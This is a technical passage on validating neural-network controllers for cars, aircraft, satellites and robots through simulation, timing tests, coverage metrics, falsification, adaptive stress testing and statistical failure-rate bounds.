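A small difference between two versions of the controller can grow in a closed loop, because once they choose different actions, they put the plant in different states and receive different inputs from then on. To isolate the effect of rounding, engineers therefore have to feed both versions the same recorded inputs. They also have to run the deployed version in its own loop to find out whether the difference matters.

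*Predict Before You Deploy* (2026) compared the actions chosen by several large networks before and after their weights were rounded. Cosmos still performed acceptably when its actions differed from the original's by 0.022 on the study's scale, but UVA performed worse at a difference of only 0.009. A tolerance that is safe for one controller may therefore be too loose for another.

Rounding in the simulator can also affect whether a test passes. The invented car with the braking fault does not brake at speeds strictly between 21.1 and 21.2 m/s. Starting from 24.4 m/s, it loses 0.8 m/s per step, so it should reach exactly 21.2 m/s after four steps, keep braking and stop safely. In double precision, rounding errors bring it to 21.199999999999996 m/s instead, which is inside the faulty band, so the car crashes. In single precision, they bring it to about 21.200003 m/s, which is just above the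 band, so the car stops.

Agreement between the model and the code is not evidence of safety. In the same car, code that reproduces the network perfectly also reproduces the fault. At 21.15 m/s both versions command no braking, so a back-to-back test would pass.

### Timing

A correct command can still arrive too late. From 25 m/s, the invented car stops after about 39 metres if the brakes respond immediately. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 2.5 metres, so with a 0.2-second delay the car stops after about 44 metres, just within its 45-metre limit, and with a 0.3-second delay it crashes. Back-to-back testing would not reveal this, because it compares the controller's commands, not their timing.

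Developers measure such delays on the real hardware. *Aero-VPA* (2026) specifies a hardware-in-the-loop test for a neural flight controller that times each part of the delay separately, including image capture, preprocessing, the network's calculation, a safety filter and data transmission. The developers discard any run in which the simulator falls below 98% of real-time speed, because a slow simulator would give the controller more time to compute than it has in flight.

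The hardware layout also affects the delay. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a small vehicle controls its wheels on board 100 times a second, but its neural network runs on another computer and communicates over Wi-Fi. The wireless link adds a varying delay, so an average does not describe the worst case. The developers measured the timing while the neural network was driving, since an artificial load might not produce the same delays.

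Some control loops are too fast for ordinary processors. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes that a network on such a processor typically produces an output within milliseconds, fast enough for slow adjustments to a particle accelerator. For faster loops, engineers compile the network onto a configurable chip that can produce an output within microseconds or less. If the chip uses a different number format, they have to repeat the comparison with the trained model.

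Variable timing also makes test results harder to reproduce, because a message may arrive slightly earlier in one run than in the next even when the neural network is deterministic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) argues that engineers should expect some tests of machines and their software to pass on one run and fail on another. A single pass near a timing limit is therefore weak evidence.

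### A fault in a NASA flight controller

*Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) shows how tests of a whole system and of its components can be combined. The study examined a controller from NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project, which had flown a prototype on an F-15. The team tested a 2001 model that researchers had used to study neural networks, not the flight software itself. The model was built in Simulink, a program for building and running systems as block diagrams.

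The controller was meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. A conventional controller produced basic commands, and neural networks corrected those commands and continued to learn during the flight.

The team varied 11 settings of the controller and divided the range of each into five parts. Testing every combination would have taken $5^{11}$ runs, or about 49 million, so they chose 487 runs that covered every combination of values for any three settings. Each run simulated ten seconds of flight in steps of 0.005 seconds, with the pilot moving the controls in all three axes at once.

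The team did not have the original requirements, so they looked for implausible behaviour, such as a roll rate above 200 degrees per second or an output that was not a valid number. Slightly over half the runs failed, producing "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity.

A machine learning program then searched for settings that the failed runs had in common. It found that fewer than 10% of runs succeeded when one setting of the conventional roll controller, normally 0.5, was between 0.54 and 0.60. But failures were about as common as successes across the rest of that setting's range, so avoiding values from 0.54 to 0.60 would not have solved the problem.

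The team also tried a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states software can reach, but it ran out of memory during the first pass through the control loop. When the team removed the neural networks and repeated the simulations, the NaN failures disappeared. They then monitored the network that corrected the roll command and found a step at which all its inputs were ordinary numbers but one output was NaN.

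Those inputs made the problem small enough for the model checker. The team ran it on the C++ code generated for the roll network alone, and it traced the NaN to an exponential function whose input had no size limit. An exponential grows so fast that even a moderately large input gives a result too large for a computer to store. Limiting the input removed the NaN results.

The Simulink model and the generated code both had this fault, so a back-to-back test would not have shown a difference between them. A mathematical proof about an idealised controller could also have missed it, because the exponential of a real number is always finite in exact arithmetic. Thompson and colleagues write that simulation "cannot guarantee that the system is safe" but is likely to reveal unsafe behaviour that formal methods miss when applied to simplified systems. Their result supports the second claim, but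 it does not show that the corrected controller was safe, because they had no full set of requirements to test it against.

### Missing limits in Simulink models

A missing limit is easier to notice if engineers normally represent limits as separate blocks. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) compared the number of blocks of each type in 31 conventional controllers and 31 that used neural networks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or fuzzy logic. One category included saturation blocks, which cap a signal, and rate limiters, which restrict how fast it can change.

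At least one block from this category appeared in 32.3% of the conventional controllers and 12.9% of the AI-enabled ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that safety limits have moved from the visible structure of the model into training, where designers use penalties to discourage unsafe actions. This would make testing harder. An engineer can test a saturation block by sending it an excessive command and checking that the output stays within the limit, but has to search through many situations to find out whether a network has learned to stay within one.

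The evidence for a general shift is weaker than it appears from the two percentages. Of the 31 AI-enabled controllers, 23 used reinforcement learning. All 23 had the same standard structure, and none contained a block from this category. Four of the other eight did, a larger share than among the conventional controllers. The difference may therefore be due more to one popular template than to the use of AI. The count also excluded the plant, so it would miss a limit that engineers had placed in a model of the actuators.

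Yusuf and Gaaloul also asked 13 practitioners to assess 12 of the models from screenshots. On a scale from 1 to 5, the practitioners rated limiting blocks as more essential in AI-enabled controllers (3.1) than in conventional ones (2.5), although these blocks were rarer in the AI-enabled controllers. The researchers suspect that the participants mistook other signal-processing blocks for limits. If so, a visual review could falsely reassure engineers, who would need to run the model to check that a limit works.

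Ports, interfaces and subsystems made up 72.0% of the blocks in AI-enabled controllers and 68.8% in conventional ones, so tests at the model stage mostly run the blocks around the neural network.

### From simulation to orbit

Some tests on real hardware are open-loop. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes unit tests, replays of past experiments and closed-loop simulation for networks that help control the plasma in the MAST-U fusion experiment. A replay can show that the code handles realistic data correctly, but the recorded data do not change in response to new commands.

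In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of traditional spacecraft testing and call for a closed loop at every stage. They applied their approach to a small satellite with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network chose target orientations, and a conventional control system turned the satellite towards them. The task was to keep a sensor pointing in a required direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

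The team first ran thousands of simulations using basic equations of motion, including searches for difficult cases, and then used a more detailed model of the satellite. Next, they ran the controller on the same type of processor as the spacecraft uses and connected it to the simulation for ten tests. For eight more tests, they added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove real reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a satellite).

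The processor tests revealed two problems in the connection between the network and the rest of the spacecraft. The network was sending new targets too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team reduced the frequency. The calculation of the target orientations also contained an error. The team could correct both problems before the flight.

In orbit, the satellite kept the sensor away from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds it stopped meeting the pointing requirement because it had to turn away as the Sun approached the required direction. The team reported comparisons of the flight data with basic simulation, processor-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop tests, and the data closely matched all three. The difference in orientation was usually below 5 degrees and was largest while the satellite settled after big turns.

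Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit, but their comparison supports a narrower claim because they reran the tests after the flight with the satellite's actual starting conditions. They acknowledge that nobody could have known those conditions precisely in advance and that preflight tests mainly provide trends and expected limits. The published comparison also covers only one manoeuvring task on one satellite, and the hardware tests did not include faulty sensors or actuators.

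For future missions, the team recommends basic simulation to improve the design quickly, processor tests to check timing and interfaces, and tests with the complete hardware only for high-risk scenarios and final designs.

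## Edge-case testing with chosen cases and with automated search

Representative scenarios mostly test a controller in common situations, because a realistic distribution contains few rare ones. Edge-case testing focuses on the rare situations, using cases that engineers choose or that an automated search finds.

### Cases that engineers choose

In boundary-value testing, testers run the controller at the lowest and highest permitted values of each input, and again just inside them. In conventional software, this catches errors such as coding "less than" where the requirement is "at most". A trained network contains no written conditions of this kind, but its input limits are still worth testing, because fewer training examples surround a point at the edge of the range than a point in the middle.

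Each ACAS Xu network has five continuous inputs. Setting every input to its lowest or highest value gives $2^5 = 32$ corner cases, or 1,440 for all 45 networks. Testers can also check whether the network treats equivalent angles the same way. If directions run from −180 to 180 degrees, both ends mean that the intruder is directly behind, so the network should give the same advisory for both. But the two values are at opposite ends of the input range, and nothing in the network's structure makes the two advisories agree.

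Boundary tests provide little evidence about the middle of the range. The hypothetical car whose network fails to brake between 21.1 and 21.2 m/s still stops safely in boundary tests at 0, 0.1, 24.9 and 25 m/s.

For an input outside the permitted range, testers may have no correct command to compare with the network's output. An intruder flying at 1,300 feet per second is faster than any in the ACAS Xu training data, yet the network still produces one of its five advisories. Testers therefore check whether another part of the system rejects the reading, limits it or switches to a simpler controller. The NASA flight controller that produced "not a number" had no such limit on the input to its exponential function.

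In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault during a run, such as freezing a sensor, adding a constant error to its readings, dropping messages or delaying a command. Suppose the invented car's speed sensor reads 0.15 m/s too high. From 25 m/s, the car brakes normally until its true speed is 21.0 m/s. The sensor then reads 21.15 m/s, the network stops braking, and the car crosses the 45-metre mark at 76 km/h. The same start is safe with a perfect sensor. The error is below 1%, which a sensor specification might permit.

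Zhang and Li reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on neural network control software and found that fault tolerance was among the most studied properties. None of the papers focused on common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once, as when low sun blinds two identical cameras. A test that disables one camera at a time would not reveal this problem.

Combinations of conditions are harder to choose because there are so many. Ten conditions with four levels each give $4^{10}$ combinations, or about a million. Thompson and colleagues instead covered every combination of any three settings, but such a plan can miss a failure that needs four particular values at once.

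### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, says little about a network, because almost any input executes nearly all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is one of the units that make up a network, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold $\theta$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

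$$\text{neuron coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons whose output exceeds } \theta \text{ for some } x \in T}{\text{total number of neurons}}.$$

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that an inactive neuron, like an unexecuted line of code, may hide behaviour that no test has triggered. Unlike code coverage, it does not reach its maximum immediately. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The full test set from a malware-detection data set reached 100% coverage.

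Full neuron coverage can still miss a fault. Many networks use neurons that output zero up to some input value and then rise in a straight line. Let $[z]_+$ be $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, and suppose that a network calculates a car's deceleration from its speed $v$ as

$$a(v) = 8 - 160\big([v - 21.1]_+ - 2\,[v - 21.15]_+ + [v - 21.2]_+\big).$$

At 25 m/s, the three neurons output 3.9, 3.85 and 3.8. Their contributions cancel out, and the car brakes correctly at 8 m/s². All three are active, so this single test covers every neuron. At 21.15 m/s, however, the deceleration is zero. The coverage measure misses this fault because it only records whether each neuron has been active, while the fault depends on their exact outputs.

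Several teams have tested whether coverage correlates with failures, mostly in image classifiers. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with measures of how well networks withstand small changes to their inputs. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one measure (between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with another.

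*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 sets of 1,000 images and compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial inputs, which are images altered to make the network fail. Five coverage measures showed no moderate or strong positive correlation with that share. A sixth, modelled on a coverage measure for aviation software, had a correlation of −0.54, so sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted the distinct faults that each test set revealed and also concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection.

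By contrast, the later paper *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests that covered more "critical pathways" through a network failed more often, for every model and method in the study. But the researchers had linked neuron activations to test failures in order to locate faults. Such a measure can help engineers find the cause of known failures, but it does not show how many unknown failures remain.

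Researchers continue to propose and dispute new coverage measures. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) is a critical review, with its own experiments, of a layer-by-layer measure that accounts for the distribution of neuron outputs. Even a measure that worked well for single images would not show which sequences of states a controller's closed loop had passed through.

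Coverage may still help to generate varied tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that methods guided by coverage find fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. But retraining a network on the gradient-based failures did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided methods had found, so the two kinds of search evidently find different defects.

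### Falsification: searching with a score

A program that searches for failures has to know when it is getting closer to one. Falsification tools therefore give each run a score instead of a simple pass or fail. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the unsafe set $U$, counted as negative if $x$ is inside $U$. The score of a run with starting state $x_0$ and disturbances $w$ is its smallest distance over the $H$ steps:

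$$\rho(x_0, w) = \min_{0 \le t \le H} d(x_t).$$

An optimiser varies $x_0$ and $w$ within the permitted sets, searching for the run with the lowest score. A run with a score below zero violates the requirement. Engineers often call this score robustness.

In a version of the braking example, the starting speed may be anything up to 25 m/s and the brakes may respond up to 0.3 seconds late. The score is 45 metres minus the distance the car covers. One iteration works as follows:

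1. The best run so far starts at 20 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds. The car covers 27 metres, so the score is 18.
2. The optimiser changes the speed to 23 m/s and leaves the delay alone.
3. The simulator runs this case. The car covers 35.4 metres, so the score is 9.6.
4. Because 9.6 is lower than 18, the new case replaces the old one as the starting point for the next change.

A change to 17 m/s would have raised the score to 25, so a simple optimiser would have discarded it. The search continues towards higher speeds and longer delays. At 25 m/s with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the score is −1.6, so the search has found a crash.

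The score can be a poor guide for the optimiser when a requirement involves quantities on different scales. Two aircraft are safe if they are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically, so one possible score is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the margins are 2,500 and 200 feet, and the score is 2,500. Bringing them 190 feet closer in altitude removes nearly all of the vertical margin but does not change the score.

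### Results of the 2026 falsification competition

Developers of falsification tools compare them in an annual competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, with eight tools. For each requirement they tested, teams ran the tool ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Some tools could not handle every requirement, and some teams did not run all the tests. The baseline was uniform random testing, which picks inputs without using the score.

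Two of the models had neural network controllers. One regulated a steam condenser, and the other moved a levitating magnet to a requested position. Whenever the magnet's position error exceeded a tolerance, it had to fall back within that tolerance in at most two seconds and stay there for one second. Another model, of a car's automatic gearbox, had no neural network. The table gives the number of trials that found a violation and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials. In all these trials, the inputs could jump freely, or almost freely, between permitted values.

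| Requirement | Random testing | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles, tighter tolerance | 10 of 10 (39) | 10 of 10 (73) | 10 of 10 (367) |
| Magnet settles, looser tolerance | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 (326) | 0 of 10 |
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (473) | 0 of 10 |
| Car stays below 50 for 8 seconds if engine speed stays low | 10 of 10 (251) | 10 of 10 (252) | 9 of 10 (545) |

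When violations were common, random testing did at least as well as the directed tools. Slightly loosening the magnet's tolerance made violations so rare that random testing found none in ten trials, while ForeSee found one in nine of the ten. ForeSee is designed to handle quantities on different scales. Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because its developers limited it to a total of 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements.

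A tool that works well on one requirement can fail on another. ARIsTEO found no violation of the last requirement in the table in any of its ten trials, although random testing found one every time. ARIsTEO was built for models that take hours to simulate, so it searches a fast approximation of the model and checks promising cases on the original. A developer who had used only ARIsTEO might have concluded that this gearbox met the requirement.

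Neither random testing nor any directed tool with a reported result found a violation of a third requirement on the magnet controller. These trials cannot show whether the controller meets the requirement or the tests missed a violation.

The organisers also rerun the failing inputs that each team submits. In a fuel control model, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The checking program rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the file format had rounded slightly lower angles up to exactly 61.2. Engineers who search near a boundary therefore have to store their cases precisely enough to reproduce them.

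### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

Falsification can produce failures that hardly matter. Another driver can always cause a crash by swerving into the test car's lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely way to reach a failure. Let $p(w_t \mid x_t)$ be the probability density of disturbance $w_t$ in state $x_t$, which measures how plausible that disturbance is. The search tries to solve

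$$\max_{w_0,\dots,w_{T-1}} \;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(w_t \mid x_t) \quad \text{subject to } x_T \in U.$$

The method uses reinforcement learning to train a program that controls the environment, such as the wind or the other aircraft, while the controller under test stays as it is. The program learns to maximise the total of these rewards:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,} \\ \log p(w_t \mid x_t) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

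where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure. If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause failures and then looks for more plausible ones. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Two disturbances with densities of 0.1 and 0.01 earn −2.3 and −4.6, and the total of −6.9 is the logarithm of their product.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X that used numeric tables rather than neural networks. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the team could not read or set the software's internal state. Instead, the search selected the starting numbers, or seeds, for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point.

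The search method was Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of seed, extends each new branch to the end of the encounter with random choices, and uses the total reward to decide which branches to explore further. It also sometimes tries branches it has rarely visited, in case an early result was misleading.

The team took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model and ran 2,000 simulations from each. The search varied how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The sensors were perfect, and pilots always obeyed advisories, responding after five seconds to a first advisory and after three seconds to later ones. The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of the 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 out of 100 with three.

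Those percentages are not collision rates, because the team chose starting positions that were likely to lead to an NMAC and the search then steered the pilots towards one. In one case, a pilot was advised to climb but took five seconds to respond. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during that time, so following the advisory then meant climbing towards the other aircraft from below.

The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they manoeuvre around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which suggests that the weakness was real and not a quirk of the simulator.

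Given the same computing time as the automated search, random simulation found no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from the 100 two-aircraft starting positions, though it can find them with more runs. In almost six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had an NMAC probability of about 0.00017, or one in 5,700. The search needs far fewer runs to find failures, but random simulation also measures how often they occur.

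Lee and colleagues also used the method to compare two systems, by rewarding encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A second search, for the reverse, found 39 runs that ended in an NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The 28 came from ten starting positions and the 39 from 22, so many of the runs were probably variations on the same failure. ACAS X was safer overall, but it had weaknesses that TCAS did not share. It waits longer before alerting, to avoid unnecessary advisories, and in some encounters with fast climbs or descents it alerted too late.

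Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the probability of the most likely failure path is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure path. It does not limit the total probability of failure, because many less likely paths can together be more probable than the most likely one. The bound also holds only if the model of the disturbances is accurate and the search has found the most likely path. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a path that is only better than its neighbours.

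### Adaptive stress testing of a taxiing controller

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the method to a neural network controller that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway at 5 m/s. The controller uses one image per second from a camera on the right wing. A program first shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network then estimates the aircraft's distance $d$ from the centreline in metres and its heading error $\theta$ in degrees, and the rudder command is $0.015d + 0.008\theta$.

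The team first ran ordinary simulations from 400 random starts, up to 5 metres from the centreline and 20 degrees off course, under four kinds of cloud cover. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and never more than about 1 metre away. These results alone gave no reason to suspect a problem.

Next, Julian and colleagues searched for disturbances to the camera image that would push the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. Choosing a separate change for each of 128 pixels at every step would have made the search far too large, so they set a limit $\delta$ on the change to any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then used Marabou, a program for proving properties of networks, to calculate which permitted change would alter the rudder command most. This left the search only one number to choose at each step, which set the size and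 direction of the disturbance.

The search chose between maximum left and maximum right at each step. It found no failure at limits of 0.020 or 0.027. At 0.028 it found a sequence that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and at 0.040 it found one that did so in 11. Pushing left at every step was enough to cause a failure at 0.040. This did not work at 0.035, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right first and then sharply left.

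To check whether the precise disturbances mattered, the team replaced the disturbance Marabou found at each step with the most disruptive of 5,000 random ones. At a limit of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline. Testing with random image noise would have made the controller look safe at a limit where the directed search made it fail.

Julian and colleagues also identified a cause of the failures. In the failing runs, the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between painted dashes, where small changes to the image had an unusually large effect on the network. When the researchers repeated the same disturbances from other positions along the taxiway, the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed the centreline between dashes. They suggest testing whether a second camera on the left wing would help.

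These failures show a weakness in the network, but they are weak evidence of how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway. Marabou calculates each disturbance to be as harmful as possible. The likelihood formula treats a disturbance as plausible whenever its pixel changes are small, even if no shadow, puddle or skid mark could produce that pattern. The team planned to study such marks later.

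The results also confirm that the tree search may not return the most likely path. With six disturbance sizes to choose from and a limit of 0.035, it returned a 46-step path with a log-likelihood of −249.5. With only the two largest sizes, it had found a more likely path, with 21 steps and a log-likelihood of −147.9. The larger search could have found that path too, because its six sizes included those two.

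### Edge cases written by language models

Engineers have recently begun to use language models to write test cases. GLLMPro, a tool in the 2026 competition, sends GPT-5 the requirement and the scores of earlier runs, then runs simulations with the inputs GPT-5 returns. Before each simulation, another program discards invalid or repeated inputs.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, published in October, give the models a larger part. They tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. Its controller is a network trained by reinforcement learning. Two language models, both running on a laptop, generate the test rooms:

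1. The first model reads a description of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, and writes four layouts as structured text.
2. The second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it.
3. A simulator runs the robot 50 times in each layout and records successes, collisions and wrong tiles.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise it writes one that differs from recent layouts.

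Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from the language models with two sets of 512 random layouts. The robot completed 82.0% of runs in the random layouts with one to ten obstacles and 79.6% in those with five to ten. It succeeded less often and collided more in the language models' layouts.

This comparison does not show how much the models' placement of obstacles and tiles contributed. The models' layouts usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest permitted numbers, while the random layouts used the whole range. Some of the models' layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, which put them outside the operational design domain. Adding a set of random layouts that all had ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have separated the effect of placement from that of crowding.

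The language models also covered less of the domain than random generation did. They tended to arrange obstacles in familiar shapes such as circles, arcs and walls. Hodge and colleagues regard this as the purpose of the system and recommend using it alongside random layouts. One of the random sets contained a layout with a very low reward.

Each layout has a written description, which the researchers use to group failures and find common causes. Two of the worst layouts had dense clusters of obstacles near the start, which gives engineers a useful lead. But according to its description, the revised version cleared a corridor and improved reliability. Collisions did fall from 144 to 89 over the 50 runs, while the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15. Engineers can use such descriptions to sort failures, but they need the simulation results to establish what went wrong.

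### When a search finds nothing

A score helps only if it falls as the search approaches a failure. For the original invented car, whose brakes respond immediately, the score is 8.1 at a starting speed of 24.29 m/s and 5.9 at 25 m/s. At 24.35 m/s the car enters the faulty band and never brakes again, so the score after ten seconds is −167. This failure can't be predicted from the scores on either side. An optimiser that starts at 20 m/s and takes small steps may step over the narrow intervals that lead to a crash and settle near 25 m/s, where the score of a safe run is lowest. Further runs there won't find a crash, because no starting speed between 24.4 and 25 m/s leads to one. A hundred random starts would probably find the fault.

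Part-X, an optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the range of inputs into regions and samples each one, so it does not have to follow a single slope in the score. It can also estimate the probability that failures exist. Khandait and colleagues state that it assumes the score is continuous within small regions. A region may still contain a failure so narrow that none of the samples hits it.

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence of safety when the search has higher power, which is the probability $q$ that it finds a failure if one exists. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that a failure exists by $1 - q$. The odds fall to a twentieth of their earlier value if $q = 0.95$, but only to four fifths if $q = 0.2$. If nobody has measured $q$, engineers cannot tell how far the odds have fallen.

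Testers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting some. They make copies of the controller, change the command in a small region of states in each copy, and count how many of these faults the search finds. The regions should vary in size and position, because a search that finds wide faults may miss narrow ones. The result also depends on how closely the planted faults resemble those that training produces. The competition is a rougher guide, since other tools have already found violations of many of its requirements. It now also includes five models that researchers generated automatically because the field had too few benchmarks.

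A search can be worthwhile even if it proves nothing and its power is unknown, because engineers can fix the failures it finds before anyone gets hurt. Searches found failures in the taxiing controller and in ACAS X that random runs had missed. Fixing such failures supports the claim that a controller is safer than before, which is weaker than the claim that it is safe.

Retraining a network to repair a fault can change its behaviour everywhere, so engineers have to repeat the earlier tests and search again. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a careful study of such a repair. Boeing gave a team at Berkeley a taxiing network without saying which images had trained it, so the team did not know where its gaps might be. The team searched over six features of the scene, then retrained the network with the same number of images and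 the same training settings as before, so that any improvement would come from the choice of images rather than their number.

Fixing other failures can make the system worse in ordinary use. In some of the ACAS X encounters, one aircraft flew level and then suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just as they were about to pass. Designers could prevent more of these collisions by making the system alert earlier, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary advisories in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues judged such manoeuvres extremely unlikely and left the designers to weigh the two risks.

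## What a series of failure-free runs shows statistically

A series of failure-free random runs is easier to interpret than a search that finds no failures. If a controller fails in a proportion $p$ of independent runs, all $n$ runs pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so testers can calculate how large $p$ could be before a failure-free series becomes unlikely.

### The 3/n bound

Testers commonly treat a result as surprising if its probability is below 5%. Setting the probability of $n$ clean runs to 0.05 gives

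$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred failure-free runs therefore give an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. For the invented braking car, a hundred failure-free runs from random starts would give a limit of 3%, which is above the true failure rate of 2%.

Statisticians call this a 95% confidence limit, meaning that if the true failure rate were above it, a series this long would be failure-free at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

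The table gives the number of failure-free runs needed to rule out three failure rates. The last column is based on 50 seconds of simulated time per run, the usual length of an encounter in Lincoln Laboratory's simulations.

| Failure rate per run | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99% confidence | Simulated time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 17 days |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 years |
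| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4,700 years |

A series with failures can also support an upper limit on the failure rate, but it has to be longer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need 4.7 million runs if one fails and 6.3 million if two do.

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand simulators, each running at 100 times real speed, would need 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years. The result would be an upper bound on the failure rate of the simulated aircraft, not the real one.

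Developers can shorten the test by simulating only the situations in which the controller has something to do. The US encounter model has 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, so a limit of one near mid-air collision in a billion hours allows about 6 in 100 million encounters to end in one. Showing that a controller meets this limit takes about 49 million failure-free encounters, which the same thousand simulators could run in seven hours. But the model comes from 411,867 recorded encounters, and by the 3/n rule, those recordings could by chance omit a type that makes up 7 in a million encounters. Such a type would be over a hundred times as common as the failures the limit allows.

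### When the bound applies

The 3/n bound assumes that testers draw their runs from the distribution of situations in real use. If no situation is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the rate in the tests, and $n$ clean runs limit it to $3c/n$. If encounters between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder are ten times as common in use as in the tests, a million clean runs support a limit of 30 in a million instead of 3. If the tests never include some situation that occurs in use, they support no limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

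The runs must also be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains why failures often cluster. A machine's inputs change gradually, so once they enter a region where the software fails, they tend to stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Suppose a taxiing controller handles 10,000 camera images correctly in 20 runs. If testers count every image as an independent test, the limit is 0.03% per image. But images from the same run share the same light and the same stretch of taxiway, so it is safer to count 20 tests, which gives a limit of 14% per run.

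Simulated runs that start from fresh random numbers meet this condition more easily than hours on the road. Salako and Zhao also find that assuming independence does not always make a claim too optimistic. In some of their cases, a clean record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. A possible reason is that a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while a clean record provides almost no evidence either way.

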